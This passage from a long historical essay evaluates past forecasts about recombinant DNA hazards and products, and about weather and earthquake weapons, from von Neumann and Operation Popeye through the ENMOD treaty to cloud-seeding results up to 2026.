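Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested another step in the feared sequence of events, using a type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice readily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Mice develop antibodies when they catch it, so a blood test reveals even a mild infection. If bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could infect an animal, mice exposed to polyoma DNA should be among the easiest to infect.

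Israel, Chan and colleagues first tested the viral DNA without bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Even so, the average infective dose was only between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

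Next the team inserted the complete polyoma DNA into plasmids, put these into a weakened strain of K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. They reported in Science in March 1979 that the bacteria did not infect the mice. The team also used bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as carriers. Phages with a single copy of the polyoma DNA did not infect mice, but phages with two copies joined end to end infected some when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma virus itself.

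The structure of the DNA explains the difference. Polyoma DNA is a ring, which the scientists had to cut open to splice into bacterial or phage DNA. A single copy is attached to that DNA at both ends, and a mouse cell rarely rejoins the two ends. Two copies in a row contain a full uninterrupted sequence across the join, from which a cell can make a working ring. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, working in another laboratory, had already found in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (1977) that the DNA of a plant virus, copied faithfully in bacteria as part of a plasmid, did not infect the plants they tested.

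These results are strong evidence against the forecast that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA would spread the virus to animals. They are weaker evidence about the danger of a toxin gene, which could do harm without leaving the bacterium. They also concern only one virus and one deliberately weakened host.

### Did anyone show that it was safe?

Opponents of relaxing the rules said that the NIH had designed its tests to reassure people. Grist summarizes the case made by the historian Susan Wright, who read the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned the risk experiments. One participant thought that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be the wrong choice politically. Another said that they were dealing with "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Someone wanted a "slick" experiment that would suit The New York Times. These remarks are good evidence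 that some planners wanted a particular answer. The result would have been easier to defend if they had tested a robust gut strain as well as a feeble one.

Grist's account of the outcome is less reliable. It says that the weakened bacteria gave some of the animals tumours and that the scientists never published this in a major journal. Science published the mouse experiments in March 1979 and the hamster tests that September. Live bacteria did not infect the mice, but free viral DNA, injected directly, could cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Critics reasonably objected that the NIH's public statements gave the hamster finding too little attention. However, injecting free viral DNA skips most of the steps in the feared accident, including the DNA's escape from the bacterium and its entry into an animal.

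The sceptics had a better argument in the data on bacterial survival. Stuart Levy of Tufts University found that supposedly disabled strains survived longer in people than their designers had predicted. Other NIH-funded studies found *E. coli* surviving unexpectedly well in sewage plants, in air and on laboratory benches. One member of the NIH's advisory committee opposed the 1979 exemption for K-12 because of these findings, and added that nobody had tested whether plasmids passed to the anaerobes that make up most gut bacteria. He thought the hazards looked no smaller than when the NIH wrote its guidelines.

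Berg reached the opposite view from much the same evidence. By October 1977 he no longer thought that the research was likely to spread new organisms, and by the end of 1979 he thought that cloning in K-12 was not a real concern. He explained that he had worried because the signatories in 1974 imagined laboratories using all sorts of *E. coli*, some able to settle in the gut, with plasmids that moved easily between bacteria. In practice nearly everyone used K-12 with plasmids that could not transfer themselves. Part of the error was therefore a mistaken forecast of what other laboratories would do, and the moratorium and the guidelines had themselves pushed laboratories towards the safer choice.

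The counterfactual problem arises here too, because the precautions may have prevented an accident. Later events allow a partial check, since the NIH removed most of the precautions and the number of experiments grew enormously. Berg and Singer counted "literally millions" of them by 1995 and knew of no documented harm to public health. The retests of disabled strains are also relevant, because if biological containment was leakier than people thought and still nobody fell ill, it probably does not explain the good record. The check is only partial because the most dangerous experiments, such as those with toxin genes and highly infectious microbes, stayed under restriction.

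In 1979 the NIH was relaxing its rules on the basis of expert judgement, a few narrow experiments and several years without an accident. The critics were right that this did not demonstrate safety, but much more experience since then has shown that the ordinary experiments were safe. Those who expected the experiments to spread disease overestimated the risk, and Sinsheimer's claim of a natural barrier was biologically wrong. The 1974 letter is harder to score because it claimed only that harm was possible. Berg said a quarter of a century later that "we overestimated the risks", but added that he and his colleagues had no data and that caution was sensible.

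Biologists still disagree about whether the signatories should have known better. Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues think they should have, since bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. But Grace points out that nobody established this until after Asilomar. The signatories are easier to fault for neglecting evidence they did have, such as Anderson's and Smith's work on K-12. According to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, Jim Lehrer asked Berg on American television in March 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm. Berg answered that it had been right "in that time and place", and that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

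The organisers of the 1975 conference deliberately left out biological weapons, the part of the subject in which somebody later did try to cause harm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, evidence emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer germs for war, including bacteria that resisted existing antibiotics. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms would still make more promising weapons than artificial ones, so the technique may have added little to the danger. But the forecasters of the 1970s had focused mostly on accidents. When about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence and organisms meant for release outside the laboratory.

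### Insulin, growth hormone and nitrogen

The same scientists who overestimated the hazards also expected products too soon, if Berg and Singer's 1995 recollections are accurate. They recalled that people at the time of Asilomar had predicted important products shortly, but that these "took longer than anticipated" because the experiments were harder than they looked. Berg and Singer were admitting a mistake they shared, so they probably did not distort this recollection in their own favor. They also thought that very few of the participants had foreseen how thoroughly the technique would change biology.

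One reason for the delay also made the research safer. In 1977 two groups, led by Richard Roberts at Cold Spring Harbor and Phillip Sharp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered that the genes of animals and their viruses contain interruptions, which an animal cell edits out of the RNA before it makes the protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so an animal gene taken straight from a chromosome will rarely produce a working protein in *E. coli*. This made it less likely that a bacterium carrying random pieces of human or animal DNA would do anything harmful. It also meant that a company could not make insulin just by inserting the human gene from a chromosome into bacteria. Roberts and Sharp had both been at Asilomar, where some participants already suspected that bacteria would copy animal genes without using them.

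Advocates mentioned human insulin more than any other product. People with diabetes then used insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1977 David Hogness of Stanford, who had signed the 1974 letter, said that scientists already knew the steps for making insulin in large amounts in K-12, and that there was a verified and growing shortage that existing methods could not meet. Critics disputed the second claim in U.S. House of Representatives hearings, published as *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). They argued that slaughterhouses could collect more pancreases and that pig insulin suited most patients. They also argued that bacteria might produce insulin in people's guts.

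Hogness was right about the method. In September 1978 Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre in California announced that they had made human insulin with bacteria. They avoided the problem of interrupted genes by building the DNA chemically from insulin's known structure. They made insulin's two protein chains in separate batches of *E. coli* and then joined them. American regulators approved the drug in October 1982, nine years after the first gene splicing. Hogness gave no date in his 1977 statement, but the drug was licensed five years later, which was quick for the drug industry.

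The NIH guidelines probably affected who won this race more than when it finished. They set looser rules for chemically synthesised DNA than for DNA from human cells. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, so it had to work in a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the attempt failed because of contamination with rat DNA.

Nobody can now score the forecast of an insulin shortage, because insulin made by bacteria reduced the demand that was expected to exceed the supply from pigs. Pig insulin stayed on sale in the United States until the mid-2000s, but this doesn't show that the critics were right about supply, since by then bacteria were making most of the insulin that patients used. The critics' fear about gut bacteria is easier to judge, because nobody has reported a case.

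Growth hormone took longer to reach patients. Children who lack it do not grow normally, and until the 1980s doctors could obtain it only from the pituitary glands of dead people. Genentech made it in bacteria in 1979 and won approval in October 1985. Earlier that year, American doctors had stopped using the natural hormone because some people who had taken it as children were dying of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, an incurable brain infection. In France, more than a hundred people eventually died of the disease after taking the hormone, most of them treated in 1983–85. In the 1970s debate, almost everyone who discussed danger meant the danger of the new technique, and few asked how safe the existing medicine was. For these patients, the new product would have been much more useful if it had arrived two years earlier.

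Forecasts of gene therapy were more restrained. The Spectator (1973) described treating disease by adding missing DNA to a patient's cells as "several years away at least". American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, and European regulators did not license a gene therapy until 2012. The forecast was correct because it set only a lower limit, which also made it less useful for planning.

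The biggest promise for agriculture was cereals that could fix their own nitrogen. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it directly from the air. Peas and beans host bacteria that convert it for them, but wheat, rice and maize depend largely on fertiliser. In 1972 John Postgate and Ray Dixon, who was later invited to Asilomar, transferred the genes for nitrogen fixation from another bacterium into *E. coli* by ordinary bacterial mating at the University of Sussex. Their result made it seem reasonable to hope that gene splicing would move the genes into wheat.

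Moving nitrogen fixation from a bacterium into a cereal proved harder than its advocates had hoped. The process takes about twenty genes in the bacterium that Dixon and Postgate used, and a plant would have to switch them on together in the right proportions. Oxygen also destroys the central enzyme, and leaves produce oxygen all day. More than fifty years later, no farmer can buy a cereal that fixes its own nitrogen. People who promised one in the 1970s rarely gave a date, so strictly their forecast could still come true, but a legislator listening to them would hardly have expected to wait half a century. Companies now sell engineered bacteria that live on maize roots and supply part of the crop's nitrogen, which saves some fertiliser without changing the maize.

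## Weather and earthquake weapons: public claims and secret assessments, 1955–1977

While biologists argued about gene splicing, diplomats were starting to negotiate over weapons that would use the weather, the oceans or earthquakes against an enemy. Almost none of these weapons existed. The exception was rainmaking, which the United States had used in Southeast Asia from 1966 to 1972 and kept secret until 1974. Some people claimed publicly that states could already change the climate, while others claimed that nobody would be able to for a century. The US government has since declassified many of its assessments from 1974, so we can compare those public claims with the private views of officials who had tried such a weapon.

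### What scientists expected, 1955–1968

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped launch computer weather forecasting, wrote in Fortune magazine in June 1955 that people would probably be able to intervene in the weather and climate within a few decades. One of his ideas was to spread a very thin coloured layer over ice to melt it and warm the region. He also expected climate control to lead to new forms of warfare.

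In November 1962, military scientists in a NATO group completed the Von Karman Committee's 49-page *Environmental Warfare Working Group Report* (1962), which covered the earth's crust, the oceans, and the atmosphere out to its outermost layer. The report's scope shows what NATO thought worth investigating, which required much less confidence than expecting it to work.

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked panels of experts when various inventions would arrive. For limited control of regional weather at an acceptable cost, the median answer was about 1990, and half the answers fell between 1987 and 2000. This forecast is easier to score than von Neumann's because it includes a date, a scale and a cost condition. It was too early, since no country could do this by 2000.

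The fullest public forecast was "How to Wreck the Environment", a 1968 essay by Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sat on President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted it in *Weather Modification* (1974), a record of two hearings. MacDonald argued that no state could create or stop a hurricane by force, because even an ordinary Atlantic one may draw more than 1,000 megatons of energy from the sea. An attacker would have to find an instability, a place where nature has stored energy that a small push can release. Examples include a cloud of water below freezing point, a strained fault in the earth's crust and a very thick ice sheet.

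This approach led him to reject some popular ideas. Coating a square of ice 1,000 kilometres on a side, as von Neumann's idea might require, would take a million tons of material or more. Estes Kefauver, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1956, had feared that a hydrogen bomb could tilt the earth's axis by ten degrees. MacDonald put the largest possible shift at less than a thousandth of a millimetre. But many schemes remained:

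- An attacker could seed clouds continuously over a long stretch of dry land, so that a country 1,000 miles downwind had years of drought.
- Timed explosions along the edge of a continental shelf could shake loose enough sediment to start a tsunami and guide it.
- Timed explosions in the China Sea and the Philippine Sea might set off the San Andreas fault in California.
- Nuclear explosions under the Antarctic ice sheet might start it sliding into the ocean, which would flood coasts and cool the planet.
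- Artificially timed lightning could strengthen natural electrical oscillations close to the frequency of certain brain waves, and so impair the thinking of whole populations.

MacDonald expected effective cloud modification within five to fifteen years, and discussed environmental weapons in general as a possibility ten to fifty years away. He admitted that the brain-wave scheme was far-fetched, but he overestimated the prospects of technology for manipulating behaviour through the environment, which he thought would "very probably develop within the next few decades". Some of his figures also overstated what an attacker could do. He calculated that a megaton of energy would melt about 100 million tons of ice, but the correct figure is about 12 million.

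He thought environmental weapons were highly unlikely to be attractive in ordinary battles in the near future. He worried more about a secret war, in which a country would suffer years of storms and drought and blame nature. This part of his forecast is almost impossible to check, because if the victim could not tell such a war from bad luck, nobody could show that one was not already happening.

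### How cloud seeding works

The droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing point if they contain no particle for ice to form around. Such water is called supercooled. Cloud seeding supplies the particles:

1. A pilot finds a cloud that contains supercooled water and drops burning flares into it.
2. The flares give off a smoke of silver iodide crystals. Their structure resembles that of ice, so water freezes onto them.
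3. The new ice crystals take up water vapour from the air around them. The remaining droplets evaporate to replace it, so the crystals grow as the droplets shrink.
4. The crystals become heavy enough to fall, and melt into rain if the air below is warm.
5. Freezing also releases heat, which can make the cloud rise, grow and draw in more moisture.

Seeding therefore needs a suitable cloud. It also works on supercooled fog, whose droplets freeze and fall to the ground, leaving clear air. Fog clearing advanced faster than rainmaking partly because its results are much easier to see, as when a hole opens over a runway. Scientists can't observe how much rain a seeded cloud would have produced anyway, so they have to seed some clouds, leave similar ones alone and compare a large number of both. By 1968, MacDonald wrote, such work suggested that seeding could increase rainfall from some clouds in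 temperate regions by 10 to 15 per cent, but the evidence was inconclusive.

### Operation Popeye

The US military used rainmaking in Southeast Asia without waiting for better evidence. The operation, known as Popeye, was meant to slow the movement of North Vietnamese troops and supplies into the South. Michael Guhin explained in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a secret August 1974 summary for the National Security Council staff, that the extra rain was supposed to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings. These conditions already occurred every year at the height of the rainy season, and the seeding was intended to make them last longer.

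Officials hid the operation from Congress and from much of the government. In April 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told a senator who asked about weather control that "we have never engaged in that type of activity" over North Vietnam, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. But the charts that the Pentagon showed senators two years later covered flights over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968. Members of a government study of weather modification, led by Herman Pollack of the State Department, held top-secret clearance, but neither they nor the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, on which MacDonald had served, could get information about its military use. The people advising the president on whether to accept a ban therefore lacked the results of the only large trial.

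The Pentagon finally briefed two senators in secret on 20 March 1974, and the committee published the transcript in May. Aircrews had flown 2,602 missions and used 47,409 seeding flares. According to Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*, the programme cost about $3.6 million a year, and officials called its success "certainly limited" and "unverifiable". The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. It based this on the number of flares and the condition of the air, so the estimate assumed that the flares worked roughly as theory predicted. Guhin thought the operation had apparently affected the primitive roads, but that its results were "limited and unquantifiable".

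Operation Popeye showed that an air force could run a rainmaking campaign for years. We cannot judge whether the campaign was useful, because the crews were adding rain to a monsoon and had no unseeded area for comparison.

### The hearing of January 1974

Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island had begun campaigning for a treaty before the briefing. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for his resolution, which urged the government to negotiate a ban on environmental weapons and on research into them. On 25 January 1974 he held a public hearing to find out why nothing had happened. He mainly forecast hazards, warning that if governments did not restrict the techniques they had, they risked developing far more dangerous ones that might cause irreparable damage.

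Benjamin Forman, a lawyer for the Defense Department, said the department knew too little to judge whether a treaty was wise, or to draft or verify one. Pell answered that states had agreed on the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had landed on the moon. Forman rejected the comparison because people had known much more about space in 1967 than they now knew about changing the environment.

The most detailed case against the treaty came from Pierre St. Amand, who directed cloud-seeding research at a navy laboratory in California but testified as a private citizen. He said that people could "only make rain, clear fog, and reduce hail" and that these were useful as weapons only on a small scale. He thought the rest of Pell's list was so unlikely in the next century that a treaty was premature. He joked that asking a scientist what can't be done is a good way to get a wrong answer, then predicted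 no progress in controlling earthquakes before 2000. He was about right, since people have set off many small earthquakes by pumping fluid underground but have never learned to control large ones.

St. Amand wanted to keep rain and fog techniques for use in battle. He thought that stopping a company of infantry with rain was less cruel than burning it with napalm, and that clearing fog during the Battle of the Bulge would have shortened the Second World War by several weeks. The treaty he called premature was a ban on the other techniques.

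His claims for rainmaking were weaker. He reported that, by the Philippine government's estimate, seeding during a 1969 drought had earned the country at least $60 million in foreign exchange and saved another $25 million on imported food. But when discussing how to detect treaty violations, he said there was "now no way to tell if a storm has been seeded", and that forecasting was too inexact to reveal small changes caused by seeding. The same difficulty applied to his own reported successes. He said earlier experiments had found no clear effect because their burners produced a compound that dissolved in water before it could freeze anything, and that his laboratory's flares had solved the problem. The chemistry was plausible, but in August 1975 the American delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva still reported that attempts to increase rainfall sometimes reduced it and sometimes had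 no identifiable effect.

MacDonald, by now at Dartmouth College, testified for the treaty. He called rainmaking a technology "at hand" and disagreed with St. Amand about earthquakes. Fluid injected underground at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, near Denver, had set off small earthquakes, and he believed that a better understanding of the process would eventually let people generate large tsunamis. He also imagined removing ozone from the air above an enemy so that ultraviolet light would harm all life below. He told Pell that limited rainmaking was the only one of these techniques developed so far, and he wanted a ban before the others were.

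MacDonald made another argument that did not depend on whether the weapons would work. Almost every country shared its weather observations, and forecasters depended on them. If governments merely suspected one another of planning weather warfare, they might stop sharing.

James Leonard of the United Nations Association, a private group that supports the UN, also wanted a ban, though he found nearly every proposed use of the weapons incredible or marginal. In his written statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he compared military weather research to buying insurance against "tidal waves in Utah". His one serious worry was the small chance that somebody would turn a technique into a weapon of mass destruction. He argued that America, which already had a nuclear arsenal, would gain nothing from such a weapon but would be in more danger if other countries got one. He and MacDonald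 made the same recommendation despite very different estimates of what was feasible.

### Claims in Geneva, August 1975

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to hold talks on environmental warfare. The Soviet Union then took a draft treaty to the United Nations, which passed the subject to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body of about thirty states in Geneva. Experts met there informally in August 1975, and delegates described for the record what they thought possible.

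Gerhard Herder of East Germany made the boldest claim. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1975), he said it was "technically feasible already today" to use meteorological knowledge for military purposes and so cause large-scale changes in weather and climate. In the same speech, he said that scientists did not know all the laws governing the atmosphere and could not predict the effects of interfering with it, and he described environmental weapons as still embryonic.

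Herder also proposed a way to aim a tsunami. An attacker would set off fairly small explosions at fixed intervals in chosen parts of the ocean. Each explosion would start a small wave, and the waves would add together where they overlapped. The shape of the coast and seabed would amplify them further, so the attacker could flood a selected area. Herder cited the 1896 tsunami, which killed almost 30,000 people in Japan, to illustrate the danger. But a major earthquake caused that tsunami, and he gave no calculation to show that small explosions could supply comparable energy.

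Seven years earlier, MacDonald had written about guiding a tsunami with phased explosions. Herder also quoted a Soviet warning that an aggressor could secretly wage geophysical war for many years. That warning closely resembles another passage in MacDonald's essay. Herder did not mention MacDonald, and the ideas may have arisen separately, but the three statements should not count as three independent forecasts.

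Canada tried to make the discussion more rigorous with a working paper, CCD/463, that rated 19 techniques. Its delegate, Arthur Rowe, said the paper assessed each technique's feasibility, military potential, possible countermeasures and any peaceful uses. He stressed that the ratings were highly preliminary. Even a rough list was useful to diplomats with no scientific training. A week later Iran's delegate, M. Fartash, admitted that as a non-specialist he found it hard to know which items in the Soviet draft had any immediate relevance and which were "sheer conjecture".

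Fartash concluded that only fog dispersal was fairly reliable. He cited the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, which described weather modification as "still largely at the research stage". He still supported a treaty, because he thought states would give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depended on it. Poland's delegate, Eugeniusz Wyzner, made the same argument in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1975) and urged his colleagues not to be deterred by "the unexplored, the untested or the unheard-of".

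The American delegate, Joseph Martin, gave the most careful assessment. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eightieth Meeting* (1975), he said that clearing cold fog was routine and that seeding could change local rainfall by perhaps 30 per cent under certain limited conditions, but that nobody had a reliable way to change the climate. He said a nuclear explosion could not trigger an earthquake more powerful than itself unless one was already imminent nearby. Pumping fluid into a fault could cause small local earthquakes, but an attacker would have to work at the site with elaborate equipment and hundreds of millions of gallons of fluid. He found using this method as a weapon "almost inconceivable". He and MacDonald agreed about what had happened near Denver but disagreed about whether anyone could make a weapon out of it.

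### What American officials believed in private

Martin's public account was close to what his government had concluded in secret a year earlier. On the day of Pell's hearing, the National Security Council had formally asked the Pentagon to examine the military uses of environmental modification. The Department of Defense's resulting report, *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, found no capability to alter the oceans, the solid earth or the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere) in a controlled and militarily useful way. It judged that "the state-of-the-art is minimal" even for modifying fog and rain, where techniques were most advanced. The Pentagon's only two operational programmes cleared fog.

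The following table compares the main public claims with these secret papers.

| Technique | St. Amand, January 1974 | MacDonald, 1968 and 1974 | Herder, August 1975 | Secret US papers, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making rain | Works now | Works now, within limits | Large-scale weather change feasible now | Operational or nearly so, but crude |
| Changing climate | Not possible now | Possible in future | Feasible now | Computer research only |
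| Making tsunamis | No way to do it | Possible with phased explosions | Possible with small, timed explosions | No capability, and effects uncontrollable |
| Causing large earthquakes | No progress before 2000 | Possible once better understood | A concern, but no method given | No capability or theoretical basis for control |

Guhin added the practical objection that a commander could use rainmaking only if the right clouds appeared over the right place when rain would help, and if trained crews were ready. The armed forces could have crews ready, but the clouds were a matter of luck, so he called rainmaking a "weapon of opportunity".

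Senior officials discussed the subject on 28 August 1974 under Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* record that Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy at the State Department, insisted that the United States could create earthquakes. Kissinger doubted it, recalling public fears that an underground nuclear test in Alaska's Aleutian Islands would cause earthquakes, which it had not. He then asked whether one could start an earthquake in Nevada and send it to Siberia. Officials told him this was impossible, and Robert Miller of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the method would fail "unless the enemy moves onto the fault first".

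These private assessments deserve more weight than most of the public ones. The military wanted to keep its options open, so it had a reason to exaggerate the value of environmental weapons, yet it reported that most of them did not exist. The officials knew much less about the Soviet Union. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, said at the meeting that his department had no idea of Soviet capabilities or intentions. Kissinger guessed that the Soviet leaders had wanted something to sign at the summit or feared American technology, but he could not rule out that they had discovered something.

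The Pentagon did see promise in disturbing the ionosphere, which it thought might disrupt radio communications and the detection of missile launches if anyone learned to control the effects. Guhin left the ionosphere out of the treaty options he gave Kissinger and suggested further study.

### "Everything except the things we know how to do"

Kissinger's group had three options to consider:

- Option 1 placed no limits on environmental warfare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred it.
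- Option 2 banned military uses with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects". The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported it, and the Joint Chiefs said it would do no serious harm.
- Option 3 banned all hostile uses, including rainmaking and fog modification in battle. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted this one.

Guhin warned that critics at home and abroad might attack Option 2 because it would rule out "everything except the things we know how to do" and had already done. It would ban artificial earthquakes, tsunamis, steered hurricanes and climate change, none of which anyone could produce, but permit localised rainmaking. This appealed to the Joint Chiefs, who would give up almost nothing under the ban.

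Guhin thought the military case for keeping rain and fog weapons was weak, even after Popeye. He still recommended starting with Option 2, because other countries could probably detect a large operation but might miss a few seeded clouds. Kissinger's *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a memorandum to President Gerald Ford, repeated both the recommendation and the warning about critics. Ford approved it as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union.

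In that memorandum the test had become "long-lasting, widespread, or severe effects". On 21 August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in Geneva with the same three criteria, and the criteria survived into the final treaty, ENMOD, which states began signing on 18 May 1977. In Article I, each party promises not to make hostile use of techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party. The negotiators recorded how they understood the three terms:

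- "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

An effect has to meet only one of these tests. The negotiators also listed examples of what such techniques might cause, beginning with earthquakes and tsunamis, though the Pentagon had found no usable way to produce either. The list includes changes to the ionosphere, which Option 2 did not cover. The treaty is still much narrower than Pell's resolution because it allows research and development. All the American agencies had wanted it to, partly because nobody could distinguish peaceful weather research from military research.

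It is uncertain whether ENMOD would forbid another operation like Popeye. Guhin assumed that Option 2 would allow the kind of rainmaking done in Southeast Asia, but his list of what it would prohibit included "continuous and extended precipitation modification", which fairly describes an operation that ran for more than five years. The treaty's definitions do not resolve this. Popeye's crews worked over far more than several hundred square kilometres and tried to prolong a season, so the operation was meant to be widespread and long-lasting. But the treaty's thresholds apply to effects, and American officials said that Popeye's were too limited to measure.

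## What became of environmental modification after the 1977 treaty

ENMOD left research and peaceful use legal, so scientists, companies and governments kept trying to change the weather after 1977, mostly to fill reservoirs, protect crops from hail or weaken storms. None of them was building a weapon, but a weather weapon would rely on the same physics. If seeding can add only a little water to a reservoir, for example, it can't flood an enemy's road with much more. The results of this peaceful work therefore test what people claimed in the 1960s and 1970s.

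### Hurricanes

The US Navy and the Weather Bureau began Project Stormfury in 1962 to weaken hurricanes. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye, and the tighter the ring, the faster they blow. The scientists planned to widen it:

1. Aircraft would drop silver iodide into clouds just outside the eyewall, which the scientists believed were full of supercooled water.
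2. The water would freeze and release heat, so these clouds would grow.
3. The growing clouds would compete with the old eyewall until a new one formed farther out.
4. Air circling farther out moves more slowly, just as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out their arms. In the ideal case, air that moved 25 per cent farther out would lose 20 per cent of its speed.

The scientists expected only part of this effect. But according to NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, even a 10 per cent reduction in wind speed would have been worthwhile, because a hurricane's destructive power rises so steeply with wind speed. The eyewall was also the sort of instability that MacDonald later said anyone hoping to use weather as a weapon should look for.

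Aircraft seeded four hurricanes on eight days between 1961 and 1971, including one storm the year before Project Stormfury formally started. On four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent. The scientists blamed the other four on faulty seeding or badly chosen storms. Hurricane Ginger in 1971, for example, had no well-defined eye, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury*. Because the scientists could explain every failure this way, eight days of seeding could hardly count against the theory. Proving it would have taken several hundred experiments, according to the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction*. Suitable storms were rare in the Atlantic. The Pacific has two to three times as many, but the countries around it refused to let the project work there.

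Between 1977 and 1980, researchers with better instruments watched the eyewalls of four unseeded hurricanes move outward, much as they had in the seeded storms, so the movement was not evidence that seeding had changed those storms. Direct sampling also showed that hurricane clouds contain too little supercooled water and too much natural ice for seeding to work. The seeding project ended in 1983. Hugh Willoughby and colleagues, who reviewed it two years later, wrote that control of hurricanes had "seemed to be physically attainable in the beginning".

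People who expected hurricane control overestimated its feasibility. St. Amand was right to leave hurricanes off his 1974 list of what was possible. Japan and Australia are again studying how to suppress tropical cyclones. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, cites a researcher who advises the Australian programme as saying it was still years away from measurements in real storms.

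### Rain and snow

St. Amand did say that people could make rain, and this claim took much longer to check. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found "no convincing scientific proof" that deliberate weather modification worked. Garstang (2005), the committee's chair, added in his Senate testimony, *Critical Issues in Weather Modification*, that there were a few exceptions, the clearest being dispersing cold fog. The committee accepted that seeding changed clouds, but said nobody could turn those changes into a repeatable, measurable difference in the rain or snow that reached the ground.

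Natural variation in rainfall was still the main difficulty. In a later project in Wyoming, researchers chose at random which storms to seed. After six seasons and 118 cases, they found an average increase of 3 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

In January 2017, researchers in Idaho tried to observe the snow added by cloud seeding directly, in an experiment called SNOWIE. An aircraft flew back and forth across the wind along a track about 50 kilometres long, burning silver iodide flares upwind of two radars. The wind carried the smoke from each pass downwind in a line. If seeding worked, snow would form along these lines, in a pattern unlike the natural snow around them. In *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020) analysed three days when the clouds were producing little or no natural snow. They removed the natural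 echoes from the radar images by hand, used snow gauges on the ground to convert the remaining echoes into snowfall, and added it up.

| Day in January 2017 | Minutes of seeding | Water in the added snow, cubic metres | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 123,000 | 79,000–194,000 |
| 20 | 86 | 241,000 | 180,000–437,000 |
| 31 | 24 | 340,000 | 187,000–480,000 |

The best evidence comes from 20 January, when the gauge under the seeding lines recorded snow only while the lines passed over it. The result for 31 January is less clear-cut, because one of two gauges at the same site showed no definite increase. Even so, the radar images leave little doubt that seeding made snow fall.

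The seeding produced little snow. The water from 31 January would have filled about 135 Olympic swimming pools, but it fell over 2,400 square kilometres, to an average depth of about a seventh of a millimetre. It is also impossible to tell from three days with light natural snow how much seeding adds over a winter. *Simulated Hydrologic Impacts of Cloud Seeding* (2026), a modelling study of Wyoming, estimated the gain at 10 millimetres of water in the mountain snow over a whole year. Friedrich said in National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) that the amount was "not as much as we hoped for".

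GAO reported estimates that seeding winter clouds over mountains increases precipitation by 0 to 20 per cent. The World Meteorological Organization would not give a range for warm-season clouds, because too much about how seeding affects them is still unknown. Operation Popeye seeded monsoon clouds, which are warm-season clouds, so the later research does not settle how much rain the operation produced.

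Recent trials have not changed the picture much:

- In October 2025 the Delhi government and an engineering institute, IIT Kanpur, seeded clouds over the city to wash out air pollution. Rediff's *IIT-Kanpur director explains why Delhi's cloud seeding failed* (2025) reported no rain in Delhi and very little in two nearby towns.
- Between January and March 2026, researchers in Utah measured 11 winter storms in a project called SNOWSCAPE, which is meant to follow the water from the cloud to the river. Deseret News (2026) reported in September that they were still feeding the data into weather models.
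- In August 2026 the American company Rainmaker seeded clouds in Alaska from drones. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) estimates that three hours of flights produced 56,000 to 80,000 cubic metres of water, using a method similar to SNOWIE's. Friedrich sees promise in the drones but is sceptical of the company's figures.

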